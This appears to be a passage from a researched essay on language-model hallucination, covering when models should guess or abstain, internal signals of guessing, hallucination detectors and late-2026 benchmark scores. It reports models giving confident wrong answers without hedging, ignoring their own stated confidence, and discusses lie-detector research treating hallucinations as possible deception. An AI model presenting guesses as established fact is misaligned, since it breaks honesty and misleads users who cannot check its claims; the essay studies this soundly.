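The argument for answering is stronger when people want an estimate. Someone who asks how long it will take to paint a room, or roughly when a family photograph was taken, knows that nobody can give an exact answer. "Around 1975" answers the question about the photograph, even if the model has little chance of naming the exact year. Such an estimate is unlikely to mislead anybody, provided that it doesn't look more precise than it is.

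Guesses are also useful when they are quicker to check than to find. If finding the answer from scratch takes S minutes, checking a guess takes C minutes, and the guess has a probability p of being right, the expected time with the guess is

C + (1 − p)S

Checking a guess before searching saves time on average when p, the chance that the guess is right, is greater than C/S, where C is the time a check takes and S is the time a search takes. If a search takes ten minutes and a check takes one, any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right saves time on average. The likely country, at 80%, cuts the expected time from ten minutes to three. The city guess, at 15%, still saves half a minute, even though it would lose points on average under the old SAT rule. A guessed birthday would waste nearly the whole minute it takes to check.

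This is a good reason to give the guess, but not to give it without a caveat, because people who take an answer as established fact have no reason to check it.

### Whether users would leave

Another objection to abstention is commercial. In 2025 Wei Xing, a critic of OpenAI's proposal, predicted that users accustomed to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly" if chatbots often admitted ignorance. In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, the language technology researcher Erik Velldal partly disagrees. He thinks people want clear answers, but not wrong ones, and he would prefer a model to admit that it doesn't know. But he agrees that a model that declines too often for fear of being wrong wouldn't be much use.

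How many users would leave presumably depends on how often they saw "I don't know", which would be far less often in everyday use than on a test as hard as SimpleQA. Comparing how many people keep using a chatbot with how many keep using a more cautious version of it would be a much better test than either man's intuition.

Companies have reasons to prefer a guess to no answer. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI makers could do more to limit invented answers but were putting speed and scale first. It also reported that embarrassing errors and unreliability were holding back adoption, so guessing can lose a company users too. Even if Xing is right about what users would do, that explains only why a company might want its chatbot to guess, not whether the guesses help the people who read them.

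*Check The Scoreboard* offers some indirect evidence on what users like by comparing models' rankings on multiple-choice tests with their rankings on LLM Arena, where users vote for the models they prefer. The scoring scheme that agreed best with the votes was usually "answer until correct", in which a model that gets a question wrong is told so and tries again. On a question with four options, a correct answer earns a full point on the first attempt, two-thirds on the second and one-third on the third. In a smaller comparison on school science questions, the rank correlation with users' votes was 0.86 for this scheme and 0.79 for number-right scoring.

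Those results fit the idea that users can forgive a wrong first answer if the model corrects itself. However, the models in the test got a reliable signal whenever they were wrong, and someone asking about an unfamiliar person's birthplace can't provide one. In another variant, models reviewed their first answer without being told whether it was right, and the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.89. Users may therefore value a model's ability to catch its own mistakes more than its willingness to guess.

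## Can a model tell a guess from a memory?

A model can abstain from its worst guesses, or give them a low confidence percentage, only if something inside it distinguishes them from facts it has learned. Even a model that always answers needs this distinction, because it should answer from what it has read about a person, when it can, rather than guess from their surname.

Scott Alexander thinks models already know when they are guessing. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), he compares a hallucinating model to a pupil who hasn't studied for a history exam. The pupil could answer every "who" question with "John Smith", the name of about one American in 10,000, and occasionally gain a point without losing any for wrong answers. Alexander argues that training teaches models to do the same, because it rewards right guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. He writes that the model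 gives its best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small".

His account of the incentives is too simple for pretraining, which does penalize a model for giving probability to the wrong words. But his claim that models know their guesses are unlikely to be right doesn't depend on that account. He supports the claim with a finding about the models' internals.

### The lie-detector evidence

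Alexander's evidence is that features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates. He probably means a result from *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety and academic co-authors. Alexander described the paper in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*.

The researchers gave a model pairs of tasks, one to do honestly and one to do dishonestly, and compared the network's internal values. They used the differences to find a pattern that was stronger in honest answers. Adding this pattern to the network's values made the model more honest, even when the prompt told it to lie. Alexander reported that the pattern weakened whenever the model hallucinated, and concluded that hallucinations are lies.

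The result suggests that hallucinations and lies have something in common inside the model, but not necessarily an intention to deceive. A model usually recalls a fact when it answers a factual question honestly, and has to make something up when it answers dishonestly. A pattern that separates honest from dishonest answers could therefore reflect only whether the model is recalling a fact.

One of the paper's examples can be read in a similar way. The detector registered slight dishonesty while the model was truthfully reporting a grade of D-minus. The researchers thought the model had considered lying, because it gave "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3%. But a model that was just unsure which letter to write would also have given them nearly equal probabilities.

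Lie detectors for models are hard to validate. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites earlier tests in which detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another.

Alexander originally called his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. His weaker claim is more plausible, since a model could have an internal sign that an answer is unlikely to be right without intending to deceive.

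### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a sign of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They traced the steps that determine whether the model answers a question. A pathway that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default and stays active when a name is unfamiliar. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this pathway, and the model then answers.

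IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how researchers tested this by asking Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. Claude declined to answer. When they artificially activated the network's signals of familiarity, Claude began to invent facts about him.

So the model can recognize unfamiliar names, but a familiar name doesn't guarantee that it knows the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in the field, which three other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer.

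The answer looks like an educated guess, because it fits Karpathy's field and period. If familiar names generally lead to guesses like this, the riskiest questions are about people whose names the model recognizes but about whom it has learned little.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) looked for a similar signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, meaning it had an 81.4% chance of ranking a randomly chosen known name and unknown name in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal values scored 0.887, but the improvement was not statistically clear.

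Turning this feature up or down did not make the model better at declining the right questions. So researchers may be able to read a signal inside a model even if the signal has little influence on what the model does.

Other studies have found signs of hallucination itself. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who could reliably predict a model's hallucinations from fewer than 0.1% of its neurons. Those neurons were already present after pretraining. *Ghost Tracks* reports what it calls preliminary evidence that true answers tend to have one dominant internal feature, while hallucinations have several competing ones. This difference would help detect a guessed birthday, since no date stands out. It would probably help less when a model guesses someone's country from a surname that strongly suggests one, because a wrong guess would also have one dominant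 candidate.

### Abstention signals that come too late

A model may also have information about whether it can answer but fail to use it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The researchers identified the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then calculated

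margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

The researchers used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a passage or documents that lacked the necessary information. Across all the models and question sets, the margin had a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913), which means it was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about four times out of five.

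Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The figure was 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B and 41% for Gemma 3 4B. This is consistent with the AUROC, which measures only how well the margin ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones. Suppose two answerable questions have margins of 6 and 4, and two unanswerable ones have margins of 3 and 1. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the model answers all four questions because every margin is positive.

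Nguyen and colleagues gave each part of the network a dial to find out which parts produce the margin. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every dial towards fully on or fully off. The parts that resisted this pressure were the parts that produced the margin, about 5% of the network in a typical model. Parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than parts that promote abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the margin grew in favour of answering through the first 80% of the network, even when the model eventually abstained.

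The late correction was often too weak. False abstentions almost disappeared when the researchers greatly amplified the parts that promote answering. But the models still answered many unanswerable questions, even when the researchers amplified the parts that promote abstaining up to a thousand times.

A small classifier using the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also cut the false abstention rate from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network therefore contains useful information that it loses when it combines everything into a single preference.

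Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of control, not of knowledge. The classifier's improvement partly supports this, but the classifier still made the wrong choice nearly a fifth of the time. A good average AUROC also doesn't show that every question the models wrongly answered had a warning signal.

The study deliberately excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most failed educated guesses. A question about a stranger's birthplace is answerable even if the model never learned the answer. Detecting that a passage doesn't mention the birthplace is a different task from detecting that the model guessed a plausible city from the person's surname.

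### Surnames that predict the answer

Alexander's "John Smith" is easy to detect as a guess because a model with accurate probabilities gives it only a 0.01% chance of being right. An inference with an 80% or 90% chance is much harder to distinguish from a memory. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests such inferences in models whose training data the researchers fully controlled.

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and the employer's city. They linked each surname to particular attribute values. With probability ρ, a person got the value linked to their surname, and otherwise got one picked at random from all possible values. If ρ is 0, the surname is no help in guessing the attributes. If ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname is right slightly more than 90% of the time,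 because the random pick is sometimes the linked value.

They trained small models on 10,000 of these people, with 50 different descriptions of each, and then trained the models to answer questions about half of them. To test hallucination detectors, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of strangers they created by changing those people's middle names. A detector had to separate the answers about the 2,000 people from the answers about the strangers, without knowing anyone's real birthplace.

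They tried five detectors. Perplexity is low when the model gave its own answer a high probability. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and window entropy is the same measure taken over a short stretch of text. An attention score detects unusual patterns in how the network passes information between words. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values.

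Some of the detectors worked well when ρ was 0. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models were less confident about strangers when names revealed nothing. As ρ rose, detection became much worse, and at 0.9 most of the methods could no longer pick out the strangers with reasonable precision. The same happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, on the invented facts.

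A simplified example shows why perplexity and entropy stop working. Suppose there are 100 cities, each a single token, and the model has learned exactly how well surnames predict birthplaces. When it guesses a stranger's birthplace, the measures are as follows:

| ρ | Probability of the likeliest city | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 2.0 | 4.3 bits |
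| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 bits |
| A perfectly remembered birthplace, for comparison | 100% | 1.0 | 0 bits |

If the model gives its guesses about strangers a probability of 90%, a detector could still separate them from remembered birthplaces, as long as the model gave every remembered birthplace close to 100%. But models remember some facts better than others. If the model gives some remembered birthplaces only 85%, they will look more doubtful than the guesses.

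The linear probe's poor performance is more surprising, since it could use much more of the network's internal information. One possible reason is that the memories themselves had changed. If the surname already gives the right city for 90% of people, storing those people's birthplaces one by one would do little to improve the model's predictions during training. The model might then answer a question about someone in its training data the same way it would for a stranger with the same surname.

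Correlations with the wording of a question caused similar problems. In another test, the researchers tied one attribute to a fixed form of question. Perplexity was an almost perfect detector without this link, but a poor one when the link was strong.

### Refusal training and size

The researchers also tried to train the models to abstain. They added questions about strangers to the training examples, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, and then tested the models on other strangers and on people from the pretraining data.

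When the correlation ρ was higher, the trained models abstained less often on questions about people who weren't in the training data. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people who were, almost always because they said "I don't know" rather than giving a wrong answer.

This is understandable, because the training examples conflicted. The right answer for one person might be a birthplace, while for another with the same surname it was "I don't know". To get both right, the model had to rely on the full name and ignore the surname, which was the more useful clue in the rest of its training. Learning to abstain on one attribute also didn't help with others. For example, a model trained to abstain on strangers' birthplaces was no better at abstaining on their employers.

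Larger models did no better than smaller ones, so the researchers called these hallucinations "immune to model scaling". That claim is too strong for the evidence, because the models had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters and learned from a small, artificial set of facts. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem, but it can't show what happens in a model hundreds of times larger.

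### The check on GPT-5 and other real models

Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on ordinary text, so for real models the researchers used Wikipedia as a substitute. They measured how often the subjects mentioned in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same articles:

overlap = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either

Researchers gave SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and sorted the answers into five groups by overlap. When the overlap was higher, the models rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently across ten attempts.

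When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The model seems to have relied on the wrong society's association with Adve's profession instead of recalling a fact about her.

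The researchers tested the five detectors only on the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. As overlap rose, every detector became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and most did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. They ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through interfaces that don't expose a model's internal values. For those two, they showed that confidence rises with overlap, but not that every kind of detector would fail.

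Overlap is also a rough substitute for ρ. It may be higher for subjects that appear more often in a model's training data, in which case some of the extra confidence is justified. SimpleQA could exaggerate the problem too, because OpenAI kept only questions that its own models had got wrong at least once. That filter favors questions for which the obvious guess is wrong. A model that relies on common associations would probably do better on everyday questions.

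### Why a good learner is confident about strangers

The surname paper also offers a theorem about kernel regression to explain why confidence fails as a detector. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new case from the answers for similar cases in the training data. The theorem represents each person as a point on a sphere, and each question has two possible answers, scored +1 and −1. In what the paper calls correlation regions, 99% of people have the same answer. In the rest of the sphere, called the noisy region, the answer is random, with +1 and −1 equally likely.

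A prediction's distance from zero indicates its confidence. The best prediction for a stranger has a size of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in a correlation region and 0 in the noisy region. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if its confidence is below a cut-off.

The outcome depends on how the learner treats individual cases:

| How the method learns | Confidence about a known person in the noisy region | Confidence about a stranger in a correlation region |
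|---|---|---|
| It smooths over individual cases | Near 0 | Near 0.98 |
| It memorizes each case and learns no pattern | High | 0 |
| It fits every case exactly and also learns the pattern | 1 | Near 0.98 |

Guesses are easy to detect in a learner that only memorizes, but such a learner is useless for questions it hasn't seen. A language model is more like the learner in the last row, because it stores many individual facts and learns general patterns. With enough data, that learner's confidence about strangers in the correlation regions approaches 0.98, so no fixed cut-off below 0.98 will flag its answers about them.

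The researchers apply the theorem to neural networks using an approximation for extremely wide networks, which may not describe a real language model well. The basic point doesn't depend on kernels, though. If a learner can predict something about strangers with 99% accuracy, and its confidence matches its accuracy, it has to be confident about them.

### Whether the correlation is spurious

In the theorem, the detector fails because it lets through answers that are right 99% of the time. It is odd to call these answers hallucinations or to call the correlation behind them spurious.

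The researchers call a correlation "spurious" when one thing doesn't cause the other. By that definition, the link between a surname and a birthplace is spurious, because a name ending in "kov" doesn't cause someone to be born in Russia. Both depend on the family's history. But a prediction only needs a correlation, causal or not, that also holds for the people the questions are about.

The word "spurious" fits a correlation in the training text better when it doesn't hold for the question. Computer scientists and the Association for Computing Machinery often appear together, but this is weak evidence of which society elected a particular scientist in 2020. The same is true of an attribute that happens to appear with a certain form of question. By contrast, a surname that predicts the right country 90% of the time is useful evidence, and ignoring it would make the model's answers worse.

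In the main experiment, the researchers counted every answer about a stranger as a hallucination because the stranger didn't exist. If the strangers had been real people from the same population, about 90% of the guesses at ρ = 0.9 would have been right. So the experiment shows that the detectors couldn't identify guesses, which is a weaker result than failing to identify errors. The SimpleQA check counted only wrong answers as hallucinations, so it is better evidence that detectors miss errors, even though it measured correlation only roughly.

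### Limited memory

A false statement can also look like a memory when no correlation misleads the model. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider facts without any pattern, such as phone numbers. The model judges whether a statement is one of the facts it has learned by giving the statement a score between 0 and 1. All other statements count as false, and they vastly outnumber the facts, as wrong phone numbers outnumber right ones.

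They prove that the minimum memory for each fact is

memory per fact = KL(scores of facts ‖ scores of non-facts)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one distribution of scores differs from another. If a model accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts, the formula becomes log₂(1/ε). Limiting false acceptances to 1% of non-facts requires at least 6.6 bits per fact, and limiting them to 0.1% requires about 10. Every further tenfold reduction requires another 3.3 bits per fact, so in this idealized setting no finite amount of memory per fact brings the rate down to zero.

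If there are a million wrong phone numbers for each right one, even an error rate of 1% means the model will accept 10,000 wrong numbers for every right number it has learned.

The model could accept fewer non-facts if it also rejected some true facts. Under the formula, a model with the same 6.6 bits per fact could accept only about 0.17% of non-facts, instead of 1%, if it rejected 20% of true facts. A stricter cut-off can therefore reduce hallucination, but it also increases false abstention.

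Guo and Li also work out how a model can best use limited memory to estimate the probability that a statement is true when its loss is logarithmic, as in pretraining. The model should give every fact the same high confidence, most falsehoods zero confidence, and the remaining falsehoods the same confidence as the facts. No confidence cut-off can then separate those remaining falsehoods from the facts. The researchers found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in pretrained models given further training on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

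OpenAI's preprint pointed out that a program with a fixed list of answers could avoid hallucination by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Guo and Li's theorem shows that such a program needs enough memory to recognize exactly what is on its list. Language models have billions of parameters, but they also have to store grammar, reasoning and other knowledge, so the share available for phone numbers may be small. This is a good reason to let a model look such facts up.

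The theorem doesn't apply to guesses from surnames, because it assumes the facts have no pattern. It does show that even perfect training data and a willingness to abstain wouldn't make every false answer look uncertain.

### Confidence and the source of an answer

An abstention threshold depends only on how likely an answer is to be right, not on where the answer came from. The surname experiment is therefore not a serious objection to thresholds or stated percentages if the model's confidence is accurate for the questions people ask.

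But the source of a model's answer matters to anyone who already has some evidence. Suppose a genealogist infers from a woman's surname that there is an 80% chance she was born in Portugal. The genealogist asks a model, which also gives Portugal with 80% confidence. If the model has independent information, the odds should rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. If it inferred the answer from the same surname, the probability is still 80%. The genealogist can't tell which is the case from the percentage alone.

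Knowing whether an answer was guessed or remembered also helps predict which people the model will get wrong. If a model infers birthplaces from surnames, it will be wrong about people whose families moved abroad. Its 80% confidence may be accurate across everyone with the surname, but far too high for the people a historian of emigration asks about. Errors from patchy memory are less likely to be concentrated in one such group.

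A model could deal with both problems by giving its reason along with its confidence, as in "probably Portugal, judging by her surname". The genealogist would see that the answer adds nothing to what she already knew, and the historian would see why it might be wrong.

Identifying the source of an answer is much harder for a model than estimating its chance of being right. When a model gives a real person's birthplace, one outside check is to ask it where invented people with the same surname were born. If its answer for the real person is different, it is probably using something it learned about her. If the answer is the same, the model may have recalled the birthplace or inferred it, and the check can't show which. The classifier in the PRISM study could often separate recall from inference, but it may only have learned to recognize unfamiliar names. For some people the distinction may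 not exist, because a model that can infer the birthplace from the surname may never have stored it separately.

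## Do current models hold back when they are guessing?

Some of the leading models of late 2026 usually abstain when they don't know an answer, while others usually answer anyway. The best public comparison is AA-Omniscience, whose net score and hallucination rate appeared earlier.

The benchmark's questions call for short, exact facts on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative documents, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

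The models have no web access, and the prompt asks for just the answer. According to Jackson and colleagues, it also tells the model to be clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results therefore show how models behave after an invitation to abstain, which users rarely give. The prompt also leaves little room for hedging and doesn't specify how serious an error would be.

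A language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question about coal coke, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct. Another question asks who came up with the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply is graded "not attempted", even though Ginet is right. A wrong guess worded this way is not penalized, whereas SimpleQA would count it as an error.

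Artificial Analysis (2025) defends the penalty for wrong answers by arguing that models should never make up facts, whereas a failed attempt at a task such as building a new software feature can still be useful. The net score is less strict, because a guess raises it on average whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with a set of 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version, v1.1, drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier scores.

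### Scores in late 2026

The table gives scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of the start of November 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra, whose scores are from September and based on the older questions. Figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published scores and rankings.

| Model | Developer | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
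| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | at most 66% | at most about 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | at most about 48% | 4% | at most 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (older questions) | OpenAI | at most about 62% | 51% | at most 43 |

The table doesn't cover the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may behave differently.

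Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable's nine extra right answers, even with 17 extra wrong ones. Fable scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable −130.

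Argon is even more cautious than Carbon. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers only 4% incorrectly, but it gets at most about half of all questions right. Some of its abstentions may be false, but the scores don't show how many because nobody made it guess.

These differences are recent. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped the index in November 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude 4.1 Opus, the previous leader, had one of the lowest rates. Google's rate has since fallen so much that the new questions are unlikely to be the main reason.

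OpenAI's models changed later. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on Jackson and colleagues' test, 57%, and a very high hallucination rate. The later GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this share fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

Anthropic's models have moved the other way. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score stayed the same. If each wrong answer lost more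 than one point, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5.

### Whether models that know more guess less

Models that know more don't reliably guess less. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. In their first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both right 39% of the time, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right 16% of the time, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

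MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 ranking, at 1%. It is a tiny model that can't know many of the answers, so it must have abstained on nearly everything. But GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures at once, so a developer doesn't have to give up knowledge to get more restraint.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it knows more, because the rate covers only the questions it fails to get right. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 fails to get 32 right and gives wrong answers to 22 of those, so its hallucination rate is 69%. If it correctly answered one of the questions on which it had abstained, it would still have 22 wrong answers, but out of 31 failures, and its rate would rise to 71%.

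This matters for Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would add 0.10 points to Fable's overall score through accuracy and subtract 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so Fable would lose slightly by answering correctly. Carbon has so few wrong answers that one more right answer would raise its score. Still, the index does what Kalai and colleagues asked for by penalizing guessing in a ranking that developers care about.

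### A laboratory's own figures

Developers also publish hallucination rates, but these can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its blog post first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% later the same day, then kept changing them. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance.

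The correction turned a roughly threefold improvement into a nearly fivefold one. Artificial Analysis reported far higher rates for the same two models, 51% and 92%, which imply a less than twofold improvement. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because a hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions and the denominator. But a single rate can't show whether a model improved by learning more or by abstaining more. The GPT-5 System Card was more useful for this because it gave accuracy and errors on SimpleQA separately.

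### Raising the cost of an error

A model that abstains for good reasons should abstain more often when wrong answers carry a larger penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost from 0.1 to 100 points. The models also had to state their confidence. The questions came from a set of graduate-level science questions, a set of school mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam.

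The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is correct, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But a higher penalty should make a model abstain more, and the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

GPT-5-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 67% on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points or more. A model should abstain if its confidence is below 91% at a penalty of 10, or below 99% at a penalty of 100, so by its own estimates GPT-5-mini should have abstained on most questions. Its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

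Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a program had applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. They divided each average score by one plus the penalty to make different penalties comparable. On this scale, GPT-5-mini would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models would have improved but still scored below zero, the score they could get by always abstaining. So the models didn't act on their confidence, and their confidence was also too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on questions it mostly got wrong.

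The test has limits. It used only 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam for each penalty, and most of its questions require reasoning, not just recall. It included only smaller or cheaper versions of the OpenAI and Google models, and no Anthropic models. A model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal signal determines whether it answers.

### Naming the option to abstain

A model can abstain often without adjusting at all to the threshold in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 small open models from successive training stages of four model families. The prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

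These are the average shares of questions on which the models abstained:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. For example, asking for a short reply led to 9% abstention, while giving permission to abstain, with no threshold, led to 55%.

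The models' choices on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that followed the rule might answer a question at a 50% threshold and abstain at 90%, but never the reverse. Without the added line, the models made inconsistent choices like this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one model did so on 40%.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model should give an answer with a 70% chance of being right when the threshold is 50%, and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the same numbers without any question or answer.

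Moon's main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they probably understate how much the largest models respond to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to it when told their chance of being right. But with the added line, raising the threshold increased their abstention on real questions by only about 3 points. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models responded to the threshold but applied it badly. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

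The strong effect of wording is also a reason to be cautious about AA-Omniscience. Its prompt uses one particular wording to invite abstention, and a model that often abstains with that prompt may abstain much less in ordinary conversation.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

In ordinary use, a model can also hold back by hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. These were Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b and two generations of Google's Gemma (Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B). Human raters judged whether each answer was right and whether its wording was hedged.

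The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the models hedged too rarely for this to be much help. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would have caught about 130 of roughly 520 errors and thrown away about 70 right answers.

The 75.3% figure may overstate the models' confidence. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely". The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

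Each question also had a second version that left out who or what it was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply is to ask which chief the user means, but the models asked for clarification or declined only 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and the error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Of the answers to incomplete questions, 48% were still right. Some of the shortened questions gave strong clues, and a model can make an educated guess that a question about an unnamed chief refers to a famous one. But readers usually couldn't tell that the model had guessed, because only 5.7% of these answers mentioned the missing information or said whom the model had assumed the question was about. Wrong answers to incomplete questions included hedges 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete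 ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The five models are all open-weight, and those that can reason at length used their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may not carry over to Gemini 4 or GPT-6. In one hint of progress, Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice Gemma 3's rate, but it asked for clarification no more often.

Chatbots also leave out warnings on questions that affect people's daily lives. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty.

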